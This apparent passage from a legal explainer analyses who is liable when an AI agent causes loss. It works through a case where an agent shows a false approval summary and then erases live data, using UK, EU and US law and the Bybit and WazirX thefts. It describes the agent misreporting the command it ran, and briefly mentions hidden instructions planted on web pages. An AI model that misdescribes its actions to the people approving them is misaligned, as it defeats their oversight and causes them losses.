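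A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a tool for reading medical scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. This closely fits false summaries, because a provider whose agent sometimes describes commands wrongly knows that its approval screen can contain similar errors. The comparison is weaker on the type of harm, since nobody was injured in the database case.

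The taskforce also considered whether an AI system's independent action breaks the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the harm. It thought a developer or deployer was "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that developers are more likely to be liable as their systems become more autonomous. That reading may go too far. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the passage is about causation, so a claimant would still have to prove a duty and a breach. A&O Shearman add that the taskforce thought it would be difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless courts develop the law further.

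Human approval complicates causation, because a person's informed decision can break the chain of causation. If the engineer saw the real command and approved it anyway, the provider has a good argument that the engineer's decision caused the loss. That argument is much weaker if the engineer relied on a false summary, because the provider's own software led the engineer to approve the command.

The taskforce's view on false statements is less favourable to Maya than *Moffatt*. It thinks the maker of a chatbot is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users, and it would look mainly at the business that presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf. A provider that clearly labels output as AI-generated and unchecked is also less likely to be held responsible for each sentence, although it may still have implied that it tested the tool properly. Maya could reply that an approval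 screen differs from a chat because the provider designed it as the last description she would see before paying.

If an outsider planted a hidden instruction, the provider is less likely to be liable. The taskforce compares AI developers with knife manufacturers, who know that criminals may use their knives but usually aren't liable when they do. It makes exceptions for AI that is obviously dangerous and for companies that could and should have prevented the misuse. The second exception could apply here, because providers know that web pages may contain hidden instructions and can limit what an agent may do after reading a page.

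### What AB 316 stops a company from arguing

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, stops defendants from blaming the AI itself. According to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), Krell had in mind cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide when she proposed the bill, and she wanted to ensure accountability as the technology changes.

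The statute doesn't make anyone liable by itself. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. In September 2025, a month before the governor signed the bill, the California Legislature (2025) amended it to clarify its effect on these defences and evidence.

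Under AB 316, the provider in the database case can't argue that the agent deleted the data on its own initiative. But it can argue that an engineer approved the deletion, that the employer had given the agent access to live data or that the client should have kept backups. A provider with an approval log would probably choose those arguments anyway, so AB 316 matters less when a person approved the action than when the agent acted alone. The engineer and the employer "used" the AI, so they can't blame its autonomy either, though the engineer can still show that nothing on the screen indicated that the database was live.

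### Defective software in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and services that run in the cloud, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. It covers free products that a business supplies commercially, but not open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

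The European Parliament notes that the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put them into national law. An older agent may come under the rules if an update changes it substantially.

The kind of loss decides who can use the directive:

- It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to a private individual's property.
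- It covers destroyed or corrupted private data, including the cost of restoring the data.
- It excludes data that anyone uses for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately.
- It doesn't cover purely financial loss.

Maya therefore can't use the directive to recover the price of a room. The client can't use it either, because it compensates only natural persons and the data belonged to a business.

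Someone who loses family photos has a better claim. Suppose a home user's agent displays "delete duplicate photos" but erases the whole collection. If the user can download the photos again for free, there may be no loss to compensate. If the only copies are gone, the provider could owe at least the cost of recovering them. A freelancer who keeps photos and invoices on the same laptop can claim for damage to the laptop, because it is also used privately, but not for the loss of data used for both work and private life.

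The provider might argue that the false line was only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice about horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. The provider's argument should fail for the photos, because the software also deleted them, whereas the newspaper only gave advice.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctions in normal use, such as when an agent erases everything instead of deleting duplicates. If technical complexity makes proof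 excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The provider can try to rebut each presumption, but it can't use its terms of service to exclude liability under the directive.

The British taskforce thinks that strict product liability under the United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only if it is part of a physical product, which excludes pure software. The Law Commission is reviewing that limit.

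### Sorting cases by the interaction log

Yao, whose paper also discusses the Davos sponsorship, proposes that American courts classify an agent's harmful step by looking at the interaction log, meaning the record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and approvals. A court would ask four questions, which the engineer's case would answer like this:

1. Did a person set an overall goal? Yes, the engineer wanted to clean up the database.
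2. Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful step? Yes, the agent searched for old records and then wrote a command to delete them.
3. Did the step stay within the agent's permissions? Yes, if the employer had given it access to the live database.
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? The deletion was permanent and affected an outsider, but the engineer had confirmed it.

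Based on the answers to the first two questions, Yao would compare the agent with an independent contractor, who chooses how to reach a client's goal. A user who neither controlled nor knowingly approved the method would not normally be liable for it, and the company that built or deployed the agent would be responsible instead. If the steps were unrelated to the user's goal, Yao would compare the agent with an employee who abandons the job to do something else, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect.

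If a court takes the fourth answer literally, it may wrongly conclude from the logged confirmation that the engineer knowingly approved the method, when the engineer approved only a false description of it. Yao's broader "reasonable agent" standard avoids this result because it requires the agent to describe its planned act and then get the user's confirmation before a high-risk step. A false description doesn't meet that requirement. Yao also thinks that a developer in effect commits negligent misrepresentation if its interface presents a wrong recommendation with false certainty. In a case about a misleading summary, the court should therefore also ask whether the description matched the command.

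The proposal is practical because a judge can check whether an approval step or a spending limit existed without having to explain how a language model works. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that people may get used to confirmation prompts and stop reading them. The framework also wouldn't give Maya an easy claim under American product liability law, because the economic-loss rule would still apply.

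### How a court would trace the error

A court can decide the database case without Yao's categories. It can start by comparing the summary, "delete old test records", with the executed command, which erased live data. It can then look for where the mismatch arose, because each possible source implicates a different company and requires different evidence.

| Source of the mismatch | Evidence that would reveal it | Who could most easily have prevented it |
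|---|---|---|
| The agent described the command wrongly | The summary and the command as they stood at approval | The agent provider |
| The agent ran a different command after the approval | The approved command and the database's own log | The agent provider |
| The agent was connected to the wrong database | Connection settings and permissions | The deployer |
| Live records carried the label "test" | The labels and the history of who set them | Whoever labelled the records |
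| An outsider planted an instruction | The pages and files that the agent read | The provider or deployer, if either could have limited the agent |

More than one row can apply. For example, the agent may have described the command wrongly and also had access to a database it didn't need. In that case, both companies meet the ordinary causation test, because the engineer would probably have refused if the summary had been accurate, and the agent couldn't have erased the live data without access to it.

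Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that when several careless acts combine to cause harm, but none was necessary or sufficient for it, English law may require only that each act materially contributed to the damage. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this test couldn't apply to AI, though it wouldn't be needed in the database case.

The court then asks who could have prevented the loss and how easily. Suppose the provider let the language model write the summary without checking it against the command, the deployer (the engineer's employer) gave the agent unnecessary access to live data, and the client ignored advice to keep its own copies. A court might assign 50% of the fault to the provider, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the client. The deployer's share includes any negligence by the engineer, because employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence.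 Another judge could reasonably choose different figures.

A missing backup can turn a deletion into a permanent loss. The British taskforce says damages may be reduced if the injured party's own fault contributed to its harm, and Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that a reduction is more likely for commercial users than for others. If the client was paying the deployer to make the backups, the client's share of the blame should be small or zero.

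### Dividing a loss of €100,000

If the client lost €100,000 and was 20% at fault, it can recover

€100,000 × (1 − 0.20) = €80,000

The rest of the calculation depends on whether the law makes the companies severally or jointly liable. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share. Under joint liability (lawyers often say "joint and several"), the client can collect the full €80,000 from either company, which can then claim a contribution from the other.

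| | Several liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Most the client can collect from the provider | €50,000 | €80,000 |
| Most the client can collect from the deployer | €30,000 | €80,000 |
| Client's total if both companies can pay | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| Client's total if the provider is insolvent | €30,000 | €80,000 |
| Deployer's final cost if the provider is insolvent | €30,000 | €80,000 |

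If both companies are solvent, the choice between joint and several liability affects only who must collect from whom. Under joint liability, the client may collect the full €80,000 from the deployer, which then recovers €50,000 from the provider and so pays €30,000 itself. If the provider is a start-up with no money left, the client loses €50,000 under several liability, while under joint liability the deployer bears that loss.

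England and Germany generally use joint liability when several parties are responsible for the same damage, as does the EU's Product Liability Directive. American states differ. Florida mostly uses several liability, while Texas makes a defendant jointly liable only if its share is greater than 50%, so the provider in this example would narrowly avoid joint liability. The client's own fault can matter even more than the choice between the two systems. In Maryland and Virginia, a negligent claimant generally recovers nothing in an ordinary negligence case, so the client's 20% share of the fault could cost it the whole €80,000.

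The calculation also assumes that the client can sue both companies. If English law imposes no duty on the provider towards the client, the deployer can't claim a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, because that Act requires both companies to be liable for the same damage. The deployer would have to sue under its contract with the provider. If that contract capped the provider's liability at €10,000, the deployer could still have to pay €70,000 of an €80,000 judgment, even though it was less to blame.

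A&O Shearman describe application developers as a "squeezed middle" because they may owe their customers more than they can recover from the developer of the underlying model. An agent provider can be in that position with a model developer, just as the deployer is with the provider. A deployer that wants a different result has to negotiate it before anything goes wrong, for example by agreeing a higher liability cap for data that the agent destroys after giving a false summary.

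If the deployer took on a strict contractual duty to keep the client's data safe, an English court can't reduce the client's damages for contributory negligence. The client could then claim the full €100,000 from the deployer, subject to any limit in the storage contract.

### If the logs are missing

The most valuable record is the exact summary the engineer saw, together with the command awaiting approval at that moment. A log entry reading "action approved, 14:32" doesn't show whether the summary was false. The database's own log normally records what ran and when, so it is a useful check on the provider's records. The agent's software version, its permissions and the material it had read can help explain why the summary didn't match the command.

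The companies most likely to face a claim usually control these records. Yao would let courts treat missing or selectively kept logs as evidence of a defective design, draw conclusions against the company that controlled them, or make that company prove its case. In England, the taskforce expects judges to be able to draw inferences, or to treat a claimant's evidence more generously, if the defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. The taskforce nevertheless warns, according to the Law Gazette, that "liability gaps" may arise where claimants can't prove what caused an autonomous decision.

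American federal courts are more cautious than Yao about lost electronic evidence. A company must preserve such evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses the evidence through carelessness, a judge can order measures to offset the harm to the other side's case. The judge can tell a jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A provider that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone complains, may face no penalty. The client should therefore ask the provider and the deployer in writing to preserve their records as soon as it discovers the harm.

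### Bybit and WazirX

Two thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges involved the same kind of mismatch on a much larger scale. In both, authorised employees approved what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave thieves control of the exchange's wallet.

In February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a theft that the FBI blamed on North Korea. Investigators working for Bybit traced the false display its signers saw to Safe, the company behind its wallet software, where attackers had compromised a developer's computer. Some critics also blamed Bybit's procedures, because the signers had relied on the web page and not properly checked the transaction on their separate signing devices. Bybit bore the loss, at least at first. It replaced the missing funds with the help of loans and large deposits, and its customers could still withdraw their money.

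The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $235 million in July 2024. It said the interface of its custody provider, Liminal, had displayed something different from what WazirX's staff signed. Liminal denied that its systems were at fault and blamed WazirX's computers. Each company relied on investigations that favoured its own account. Customers couldn't withdraw their cryptocurrency for more than a year. They then received part of their holdings under a court-approved restructuring in Singapore, along with tokens that entitled them to a share of any later recoveries.

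Bybit could afford to cover its loss and WazirX couldn't, although WazirX's customers were no more to blame than Bybit's. No court seems to have decided how to divide either loss among the signers, the exchange and the supplier of the signing screen.
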